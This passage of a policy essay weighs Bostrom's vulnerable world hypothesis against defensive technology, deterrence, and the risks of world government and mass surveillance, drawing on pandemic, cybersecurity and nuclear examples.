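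**Protective equipment.** American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted N95 respirator, or a reusable rubber half-mask, cuts what the wearer inhales by 90 per cent. If the chance of infection fell in proportion, and people wore respirators in the settings where 60 per cent of infections happen, a reproduction number of 6 would fall to about 2.8. The outbreak would still grow unless other measures cut transmission much further. Ordinary masks achieve much less when few people wear them. In a randomized trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic, free masks and encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent and reduced symptomatic infections by about 9 per cent.

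A reusable respirator for every person alive would cost about $250 billion, assuming a price of $30 each. That is roughly a fifth of the yearly cost of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, and the respirators would last several years in storage. Supplying only the 20% of people who keep food, power and hospitals running would cost about $50 billion. These sums leave out distribution, filters and training, but they suggest that the obstacle is a lack of political interest rather than a lack of money.

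Once installed, filters and germicidal lamps clean a building's air without anyone's cooperation. In a room-sized test chamber, lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light removed about 98 per cent of airborne bacteria. Results in occupied buildings are much weaker so far. An Australian trial published in 2025 put ultraviolet units in the shared areas of care homes and found about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections, a difference that chance could explain. Residents also infect each other in bedrooms and at close range, where the units had little effect. Nobody has yet measured the effect of cleaning a whole city's air.

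Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine less than 11 months later. It prevented 95 per cent of symptomatic cases in its main trial, although it was less effective against later variants. Governments and drug companies have since set a goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that could be too slow. An outbreak that started with 100 cases and doubled every three days would reach everybody after about 26 doublings, or 79 days. If masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, the outbreak would take about a year to reach everybody, and the vaccine would arrive in time for most people.

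As of 2026, each component of a pandemic defence exists, but the evidence that a country could combine them to contain a germ with a reproduction number of 6 comes from calculations rather than experience.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Cheaper technology helps defenders as well as attackers, so the outcome depends on which side gains more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. Their main example is the search for software flaws, including "zero days", which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not.

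Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker is then left with, on average,

A × (1 − D/N)

usable flaws. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

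When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, extra effort favours the defender, who has fewer and fewer left to repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in a long border but a large one can cover all of it. The pattern should appear wherever a defender can stop attacks at a weak point by fully guarding it and has few enough weak points to guard them all.

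Missile defence probably fails the last condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. On average, four per cent of the missiles get through, which means 0.4 missiles if the enemy fires ten and 4 if it fires a hundred. The ship cannot solve this by firing more and more interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides spend more.

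The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them every day. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools would decisively favour defenders only if they found most flaws faster than new ones appeared. They are unsure about the short run, because similar tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender earlier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the phrase "offense-defense balance" for several things, including cost, damage, difficulty and stability. It concludes that working out how to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than deciding which side is ahead now.

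### Software in 2026

AI has since given attackers and defenders much better tools, which makes software the closest thing to a real-world test of the theory. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), AI models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

The number of known flaws has risen accordingly. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, and it is similar for flaws found with AI. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers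 had exploited 14.

A stable share of a doubled total still means about twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. Google's narrower count also rose. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google's researchers found that attackers were mostly using flaws for which a repair already existed. They suggest that AI may make it easier to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the repair changed. If so, once a repair is published, users need to install it before attackers learn to exploit the flaw.

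Finding flaws has also become much faster than fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations an advanced AI model to search important software for flaws. The company also searches open-source programs, many of which depend on volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger in early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

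This comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings were unconfirmed. Anthropic wrote in October that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the count omits vulnerabilities that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Newer figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) are better but still poor. Of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, 629 (about one in eight) had a confirmed repair.

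In the model, if both sides find 85 of a program's 100 flaws, the attacker is left with about 13 when the defender repairs everything it finds, and about 76 when the defender repairs only one in eight. A better search tool does little for the defender without people to check the results, write the repairs and install them.

The PHP emergency in October 2026 went better. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, released urgent repairs for two critical flaws. News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and others limited access to their sites while they installed the repairs. Five days later, attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. This is encouraging, but it was a single, unusually well-publicized case, and five days is a short time.

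Smaller organizations may do worse. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies only to defenders who invest. Leading technology companies do, but an organization with old software and no security staff faces better-equipped attackers without improving its own defences. Still, hundreds of independent companies and volunteer groups have kept the internet working while the number of known flaws doubled, with no world authority directing them. That is some evidence for Buterin's approach, although none of these attacks threatened harm near Bostrom's threshold.

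### Where protection falls short

Software is also unusually favourable to defenders. A programmer can copy a repair to millions of machines in hours at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to each person. Knowing more than the attacker may not be enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable AI model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model.

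Barnett and Scher consider it reckless to rely on defensive acceleration, because once dangerous capabilities are widely available, defences must work in every field where someone could cause mass death. Strong defences against hackers would not make up for weak ones against biological weapons, which they expect to remain much easier to make than to stop. They accept that defensive technology could avoid some of the risk, and suggest combining it with controls on supplies, such as DNA screening, or with surveillance that protects privacy.

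Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research, but their conditions suggest which biological defences to prefer. Nobody could stockpile vaccines against every germ that someone might design, so vaccines alone may never cover all the weak points. But germs have only a few routes into the body. Respirators and clean air block airborne germs, including new ones, though they do nothing against diseases that insects carry.

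No comparable protection exists against a nuclear explosion. Interceptors might stop some missiles, but not a bomb in a van. Bostrom observes that a vulnerability like "easy nukes" ends only when people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage, and that for nuclear weapons this may never be possible. Stored food and local power supplies could save many people from famine after a nuclear war, but they would not protect people in the cities from the explosions. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb, defence would help little, and the argument for preventing attacks beforehand would still mostly hold.

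Even where protection is possible, markets supply too little of it. A company that cleans the air in its offices pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to people its workers would otherwise have infected outside the office. Nielsen thinks that both Bostrom and Buterin leave this problem unsolved. He mentions taxing technologies that harm other people, possibly including a tax on the dangers of AI, but thinks it is difficult to charge for harms that have not happened yet. Buterin would make owners liable for the damage when an AI system hijacks their equipment, which would give hospitals, laboratories and power companies a reason to secure their computers.

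Governments could pay instead, but their interest fades between emergencies. In August 2025, the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines had been the fastest type to develop in 2020.

Poor countries would probably get the protection last. At the end of 2021, a year after vaccination against COVID-19 began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the rules for sharing pathogens and vaccines to a later annex. Unequal protection partly restores the problem of the weakest state, since a germ that circulates freely in one region can evolve to escape the vaccines used elsewhere. But this version of the problem is easier to solve, because a government that refuses on principle to monitor its citizens has no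 similar reason to refuse free respirators, and rich countries can offer them without claiming authority over that government.

The most serious problem is that defences against a new weapon may take decades to build, and the danger may come first. Buterin considers this the most convincing criticism of his first essay. His critics argue that if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, society must slow down bad technologies as well as speed up good ones. He would start with liability rules. If these were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all renewed their permission every week. He would leave consumer devices alone and avoid imposing harsh measures on small countries. But the three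 bodies would have power over every large data centre in the world, so even his decentralized programme may need some central control until the defences are ready.

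## What deterrence can and cannot do

Until defences exist, governments can try to deter attacks by threatening to punish attackers afterwards or by convincing them that an attack would fail. Strategists call these deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Neither requires constant surveillance of everyone or a world government. If threats restrained everyone who could obtain a weapon of mass harm, the case for such surveillance and for a world government would largely disappear.

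### People who accept death

Suppose a plotter thinks an attack has a chance *p* of succeeding and values success at *V*. Preparing it takes effort worth *E*, and there is a chance *q* of a punishment that the plotter values at *C*. A plotter who weighs these things will go ahead only if

pV > E + qC

Better detective work raises *q*, and longer sentences raise *C*. But someone who expects to die in the attack has little left to lose, so *C* is close to zero and a higher *q* changes almost nothing. Bostrom concludes that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. This nearly follows from his definition of the apocalyptic residual.

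Threats of punishment could deter some of the people who might use such a weapon. Bostrom's list of people who might destroy a city includes extortionists, who want to survive and keep the money. Threats could deter many people like them, but those who remain would still be too many if a single release of a germ is enough to cause mass harm.

Denial works by lowering *p*, the chance of success, so it can discourage even people who don't fear punishment. If a plotter values success at 100 and the effort at 5, the attack is worth attempting with a 20 per cent chance of success but not with 2 per cent. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report published by Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this idea to biological threats against the United States. It warns that abilities once limited to state programmes are becoming available to new actors.

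Defences deter only plotters who know about them. A secret monitoring system may catch an outbreak early but deters nobody, and publishing its details may show attackers how to avoid it. Plotters may also overrate their chances of success. Forecasters expected AI-assisted beginners in the Active Site trial to succeed about five times as often as they did, and plotters are unlikely to be better judges. Some people would also consider an attempt worth making whatever the odds.

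A plotter who gives up on a biological weapon may turn to a bomb or a gun instead. That would be a disappointing result in ordinary counterterrorism, but it would be a success here because one person with a bomb cannot kill a billion people.

### Helpers and less committed plotters

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) answers the common argument that threats are useless against terrorists because they are irrational, they value their cause above anything a government could threaten, and governments cannot find them. The paper argues that threats can probably stop many groups, and parts of their support networks, from cooperating with the most dangerous groups.

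Their example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist army in the southern Philippines. It could lose its camps, its fighters and its hopes of self-government, so they thought threats could keep it from working with al-Qaeda, and might even force it to give up information about al-Qaeda's local members. Attacking every armed group at once would instead push these groups together by giving them a common enemy.

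The same reasoning applies to the different members of a terrorist group. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, American Values*, reports the argument that suicide attackers are only a small part of a terrorist organization, which also needs financiers, recruiters, leaders and religious figures. Many of these people have money, families and positions to protect. *Global Counterterrorism* also argues that deterrence can apply to terrorist groups because they have rational leaders.

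If a plot needed a financier, a supplier and a scientist, and threats made each independently refuse half the time, only one plot in eight would recruit all three at the first attempt. Lawful companies are even easier to influence. A company that sells synthetic DNA and fears a large fine has a reason to check its customers, even if threats would not deter those customers directly.

The evidence for all this is thin. NSI (2024) describes the research on deterring terrorism as limited and only about two decades old, whereas scholars have studied deterrence between states since the 1940s. Successes are also hard to count, because a financier who decides not to pay rarely leaves a record.

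Threats against helpers cannot stop a plotter who needs no help. If an AI model took over the scientist's work, a government would have one fewer person to deter, and it could not deter the model with prison. RAND's report on AI-aided biological attacks gives advice that fits this, which is to block lone attackers and deter states. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that most of the dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed, but that the threat calls for several layers of protection.

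### Why states would not hand over a nuclear weapon

A government that supplies terrorists has territory, an army and leaders who want to stay in power, so it has much more to lose than a lone attacker. A threat against it works only if the victim can identify the terrorists, trace them to the government and retaliate, and if the government believes this before the attack.

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, examined how often investigators identify the perpetrators of ordinary terrorist attacks. The overall rate was only 40 to 45 per cent, according to a review of their work (Leah 2013, *Article Review 25*), but it was higher for deadlier attacks. Investigators identified the perpetrators of 73 per cent of high-casualty attacks worldwide, and 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a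 major ally.

Lieber and Press think tracing the group to a government would then be fairly easy, since few countries sponsor terrorism and most groups have only one or two sponsors. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, an International Security brief on the same research, adds that a government would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group it knew well, which would make the sponsor easier to identify. For example, Pakistan would not stake its survival on Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, nor would Iran on Lashkar-e-Tayyiba.

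A leader who did not fear retaliation could use the bomb directly, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only for a leader who expects to stay hidden. If the chance of identifying the group is 97 per cent, and the chances of then tracing the sponsor and of retaliating are each 90 per cent, the sponsor faces a 79 per cent chance of retaliation. Both 90 per cent figures are invented, but few governments would take the risk even if the true figures were much lower.

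The 97 per cent figure comes from attacks with guns and ordinary bombs, whose perpetrators often claim responsibility or die at the scene. Lieber and Press expect a nuclear attack to be easier to trace because it would set off an unprecedented investigation. They also say that investigators traced past attacks mainly through intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies, rather than laboratory analysis of the weapon. Their argument is plausible but untested.

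Their list of suspects has probably grown since 2013, when they considered Pakistan the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. After June 2025, inspectors could no longer account for uranium in Iran that contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. That is more than ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb, although the uranium would be easier to use in a weapon after further enrichment.

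Leah notes another gap, since the material might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan rather than from a government. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes the broader point in its title. Threats can discourage a government from giving a bomb away, but someone who steals one from its stores may not care what happens to the country. Leah recalls that the political scientist Graham Allison asked whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they expected to be held responsible for stolen ones.

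### Punishing the right government

Retaliation does not require proof that would satisfy a court. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* quotes a hypothetical case from Lieber and Press, in which Hezbollah bombs Israel and Israel suspects that Iran supplied the weapon. Lieber and Press find it hard to imagine that Israel's leaders would hold back because of lingering doubts.

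This readiness makes the threat more believable, but it also gives governments less reason to stay innocent. Deterrence depends on the difference between a government's risk of punishment if it is guilty and its risk if it is innocent. If those risks are 90 and 10 per cent, innocence removes 80 percentage points of risk. If a frightened victim would strike an innocent suspect 60 per cent of the time, innocence removes only 30. Leah treats the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that America would respond harshly to a state sponsor. But Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September, so its invasion does little to persuade other states that innocence would protect them. A terrorist group might also frame one of its enemies in the hope of starting a war.

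Fear of retaliation can also turn a state against a terrorist group it shelters. David Carter's 2012 study of state support for terrorist groups found that money and other resources from a sponsor helped groups hold together. But when the sponsor also provided a haven, the country the group attacked was more likely to destroy it by force. Carter suggests that a host state may pass on information about the group to avoid military operations on its own soil.

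His finding supports the idea that threats work on hosts, but other explanations could account for part of it. A group with a known base is easier to bomb, and governments may try harder to destroy groups that have havens. Even so, a group planning something terrible would have reason to distrust a host with a lot to lose.

### Germs, negligent hosts and hosts who cannot act

Tracing a pathogen is much harder than tracing a bomb. The attacker may be far away by the time anyone falls ill, and the first cases may look like a natural outbreak. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military cause until 1992. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and the source of the 2001 anthrax letters is still disputed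 despite a seven-year investigation.

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) lists better "bioattribution", the ability to trace a pathogen to its source, among priority safeguards. Exposing a sponsor requires recognizing the attack, identifying the group and tracing its backer. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of exposure would be only 12.5 per cent, and retaliation might still not follow. Even if an attack could not be traced, a state might hold back for fear that a contagious germ would spread back to its own people.

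A negligent host raises a different difficulty, because it never decided to help an attacker and its police simply failed to look. Some governments might be more careful if other states announced that they would hold every government responsible for attacks prepared on its territory. But the punishment would come only after a disaster that the government already had reason to fear. If the prospect of a billion deaths had not persuaded it to police its laboratories, the threat of sanctions might not either.

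Threats achieve the least against a host government that is unable to act. Bombing a government that has lost control of its territory does not help it catch attackers, and may kill the few detectives it has. Such a government needs money, training and equipment. And if the attacker works alone in the country he attacks, as the FBI concluded about Bruce Ivins, there is no foreign sponsor to threaten.

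### Rival states

Deterrence has its best record between states with nuclear weapons, none of which has used one in war since 1945. Once both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, neither could gain by striking first.

It is uncertain how much deterrence has done to prevent war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite research finding that states with nuclear weapons were less likely to go to war, but also research that questions the methods behind such findings. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025, although both had nuclear weapons. Luck has also helped prevent nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass the warning on.

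A technology that favoured the first strike would remove the reason for restraint. An attacker wouldn't have to destroy every enemy weapon if it could intercept most of those that survived. Suppose a state has 400 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them. The remaining 20 could still destroy 20 cities, but if the attacker has a missile defence that stops nine in ten, only two get through. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the danger could begin before such a defence exists, because a leading power that expected its rivals to build one might strike while it still had the advantage.

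To deter a rival, a government must also promise not to crush it if it holds back. A rival that expects to be crushed whatever it does has little reason to hold back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The United States could make sacrifices that would make the promise believable, or take steps that would make trampling them difficult or impossible.

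### Letting machines retaliate

Retaliating after a nuclear attack cannot bring back the dead and may provoke further attacks, so an enemy might doubt that leaders would do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let countries make credible and irrevocable commitments to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction, even when retaliation would also hurt the countries making them.

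The Soviet Union built an early version, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and could not reach the Soviet leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the system automatic and largely irrevocable, but by Schwartz and Horowitz's account a person still had to act.

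Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked about 1,860 members of the British public and 117 members of Parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to intervene. In the first study, 35 per cent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied an ambiguous warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. All three studies found some evidence that automated threats were more believable than explicit threats that a human leader would carry out, but this effect was less consistent. The public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of Parliament did not.

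The scenario concerned a threat meant to help an invader keep what it had taken. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already more believable, so automating it might add less credibility. Real leaders in a crisis may also react differently from people answering a survey.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a firm commitment can backfire. Suppose that one challenger in ten cannot be deterred, and that a defending state would choose to fight in 40 per cent of crises. If the state clearly signals each time whether it is willing to fight, war occurs only when a willing defender meets an undeterrable challenger, which happens in 4 per cent of crises. If it binds itself to fight every time, it deters all the other challengers, but war occurs in 10 per cent of crises because it must now fight every challenger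 who cannot be deterred.

Sawada and colleagues propose that a state should instead commit in advance to how it will signal its resolve, through laws or automated systems, while keeping the choice of whether to fight. This would avoid the worst feature of a Dead Hand: nobody may be able to stop it after a mistake. Human control does not guarantee that a mistake will be stopped, however. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

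Automating retaliation for biological attacks would make the response certain without resolving the main doubt, which is who made the germ. It would therefore make blaming the wrong party more dangerous.

### Whether threats could make every state police its people

When the danger is a deliberate act by a government, deterrence can do much of what Bostrom wants from a global authority. A state that would lose its capital for supplying a nuclear weapon already has a strong reason not to supply one. Deterrence works only while a state can retaliate after being attacked, so if a first strike became safe, rivals would still need arms control or some authority above them.

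Getting a reluctant state to police its people is harder. Deterrence is meant to keep a government from doing something, but here other states would be demanding that it start doing something. Strategists call this compellence, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that scholars generally consider it more difficult than deterrence, partly because everyone can see that the target gave in. Nuclear threats would be especially weak. In research that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that such threats work for purposes other than self-defence.

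Trade and travel penalties are more believable, and they would address a small state's weak incentive to police when most of the benefit goes to foreigners. If the penalties cost the state more than decent policing would, it would have a selfish reason to protect foreigners. Other states would have to impose the penalties for failed inspections, without waiting for an attack, and keep them up together. ScholarPeer reports that RAND's plan has a similar limit, because several of its nine measures would weaken if the United States acted alone.

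Penalties could therefore replace a global authority for small and medium-sized states that can police but would rather not. They would be much less reliable against the nine states with nuclear weapons, which contain nearly half the world's people and many of its best laboratories. Those states could refuse inspections and survive most penalties, and nobody could safely invade them. A global authority could overrule them only if they had first given up their nuclear weapons or lost the ability to retaliate.

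## The dangers of centralized control

An authority strong enough to overrule the nuclear states would have no rival able to restrain it. Bostrom listed the dangers of mass surveillance and world government but wrote little about them, because he thought most people already knew them.

Surveillance could help despots protect themselves from revolt. It could also help an intolerant majority impose its views, because people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives could no longer stay anonymous. Even without punishment, people who thought everything they did was recorded might become more guarded and conventional.

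A world government would add a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Many people might also reject the authority of such a distant government, which would then have to rely more on force.

Robin Hanson argued in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone who looks for overlooked benefits of stronger governance should also look for overlooked drawbacks. He cited the legal saying "bad cases make bad law", which means that rules written for an extreme case often work badly in ordinary cases. He also worried that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, as he thinks they did with early fears about nanotechnology. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction, uses "response risk" to mean the possibility that the remedies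 researchers recommend do more harm than good.

### Why tyrannies have ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control almost every part of life, could rule the whole world and last. The worst such governments of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler ruled for less than 13 years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

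In an early summary on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether these totalitarian regimes were bound to be brief or the world had been lucky. He thought the answer depended on succession, because a totalitarian government outlives its founder only if the next leaders share his convictions. As long as freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no freer countries to keep up with. He therefore considered movement towards world government the main political danger, and any invention that solved the problem of succession the main technological one.

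Rival states have also ended tyrannies by force. The Allies defeated Hitler, and in 1979 Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. But rivals are not always enough to end a tyranny. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, despite having a much richer and freer South Korea next door, by keeping most of its people from seeing how others live.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admitted that these were guesses, but they show how much protection he thinks independent countries provide.

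One Econlib reader replied that a world government would deprive a despot of a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for seizing extraordinary powers. That would help, although Stalin and Mao also found plenty of enemies at home. Another reader pointed out that ancient Egypt, with little outside pressure to change, kept much the same kind of government for thousands of years.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes lasting tyranny as hard to achieve. The tyrant would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. If a tyrant had a 20 per cent chance of overcoming each of these four obstacles, the overall chance would be 0.16 per cent. A world government would remove outside competition, which alone would raise the chance to 0.8 per cent. The tyrant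 could also dominate the world by capturing that one government, without having to conquer other countries.

People living under a world government would also have nowhere else to go. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, a libertarian paper that favours open trade and migration, warns that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". It adds that voters would understand its actions even less than they understand national politics.

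### Decay or competence

Hanson suggests that a world government might also slowly decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* he compares systems that keep improving with systems that get worse. Industries with many competing firms usually keep innovating, while those with very few firms innovate much less. Large computer programs and legal codes become so tangled that each change is harder than the last, until somebody replaces or rewrites them, and empires rise and fall. He leaves open which group a world government would belong to, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

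If a world government decayed, it would get worse at stopping the attacks it was created to prevent. Its police might catch 99 per cent of attackers at first and then gradually catch fewer, and people trying to work out what had gone wrong would have no better-policed country for comparison. But decay would also make a tyranny less likely to last, so a critic who expects decay has less reason to fear a permanent tyranny.

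Hanson partly resolves this in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He expects that a world government built on today's methods would be too incompetent and too widely resented to survive for long. He worries most about a competent government with bad goals. His example uses "futarchy", his own proposal for choosing policies using betting markets. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and keeping its residents content might prevent any rival from arising while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction.

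### Killing by governments and by small groups

Governments have killed far more people than small groups have. In *20th Century Democide*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered 262 million people from 1900 to 1999 ("democide" is his word for murder by government). He had raised his earlier total of 174 million by adding 38 million deaths from the famine under Mao and 50 million in European colonies. Other scholars dispute how many of these deaths count as murder. By the most widely used count, terrorists killed a little over 400,000 people between 1970 and 2017, many of them victims of large armed groups such as Islamic State. Rummel's figure is about 300 times as high per year.

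*Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* compares death rates from wars and atrocities over 25 centuries. The twentieth century had about 81 such deaths a year per 100,000 people, a third of them from the Second World War. Only the thirteenth and seventeenth centuries had higher rates. No attack by a small group was among the leading causes in any century. The figures are very uncertain, since estimates for Genghis Khan's conquests alone range from under 15 million deaths to 40 million. The comparison tentatively suggests that stronger states reduced everyday murder but made rare disasters larger, and central control might continue both trends.

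The record of killing by governments is weaker evidence against Bostrom than it first appears. Governments killed more people than individuals did partly because they had armies, and his argument concerns a future in which individuals have comparable power. The killing also happened in a world of many states, and a world government might have prevented the wars between them.

A single world government would increase the number of people one bad regime could harm. Suppose any government has a 5 per cent chance per century of killing a fifth of its people, roughly the share the Khmer Rouge killed. With a hundred independent states of equal population, about five would do so each century, killing some 82 million people. A single government would do so in only about one century out of 20, but it would kill 1.6 billion people, which is above Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The average number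 of deaths is the same, but only the single government could devastate civilization in this way.

### What a world state would want

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. The state would have to stay in power for centuries to prevent dangerous inventions for that long, so it would have reason to crush dissent, whatever its original purpose. According to the essay, at least 15 per cent of people would probably resist such a state strongly, and executing them all would meet Bostrom's threshold.

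But a state can usually keep power without killing everyone who resents it. Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and that they used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If he is right, the death toll would depend mainly on whether the rulers wanted to remake humanity, and a government that only wanted to stop pandemics would be much less deadly than the essay suggests.

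The essay makes two other charges that do not depend on mass executions. The first is that a state in full control might hold back harmless inventions because new industries create new centres of power, as merchants once did in feudal Europe. The second is that it would keep the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom himself suggests that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a state broke the ban and rebuilt its own, and the High-tech Panopticon would depend on a powerful AI with access to everyone's cameras. The essay concludes that the state would actively look for new weapons. That seems less certain, because a government without rivals would need them less, though it might still want them against rebels.

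The essay also argues that a world government would probably not use its power well. Most governments could already end their wasteful farm and fuel subsidies, but they keep paying them because the people who benefit are few and well organized. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions of people, who would each have even less reason to object.

In place of central control, the essay recommends faster and broader research, on the assumption that every dangerous invention has an antidote. If inventions arrive one at a time in random order, the danger comes before its antidote half the time. If they arrive in groups, the two will sometimes appear together, but with 100 inventions arriving ten at a time, the chance that the danger comes first falls only from 50 to about 45 per cent. An attacker may also need to use the weapon only once, while an antidote in a laboratory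 protects nobody until people have made and distributed enough of it.

### Who acts for humanity

A world government could serve some people at the expense of others without becoming totalitarian. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, draw on a school of thought in international relations that studies what happens when leaders declare an issue a matter of security. The declaration lets them take emergency measures that ordinary politics would not permit. Leaders usually do this in the name of the nation. Hobson and Corry fear that if leaders did it in the name of humanity, a global security elite would pursue its own interests within the existing hierarchy of states. They also note that people have often used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to justify violence against people they excluded from those groups.

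Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an approaching army, has an identifiable source, and an emergency can end when the threat does. A risk is only the possibility of future harm. If governments take emergency measures against everything that might one day make a catastrophe possible, the emergency may never end. Hobson and Corry regard Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example so far of where this thinking leads.

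The argument is conceptual, so it does not show how often such abuse would happen. But Bostrom's own position supports it. He accepts that one dominant superpower could prevent devastation by imposing its will on other states, even without legitimacy. The countries with the least influence over the system's rules would then be the most likely to have it forced on them.

### What AI changes

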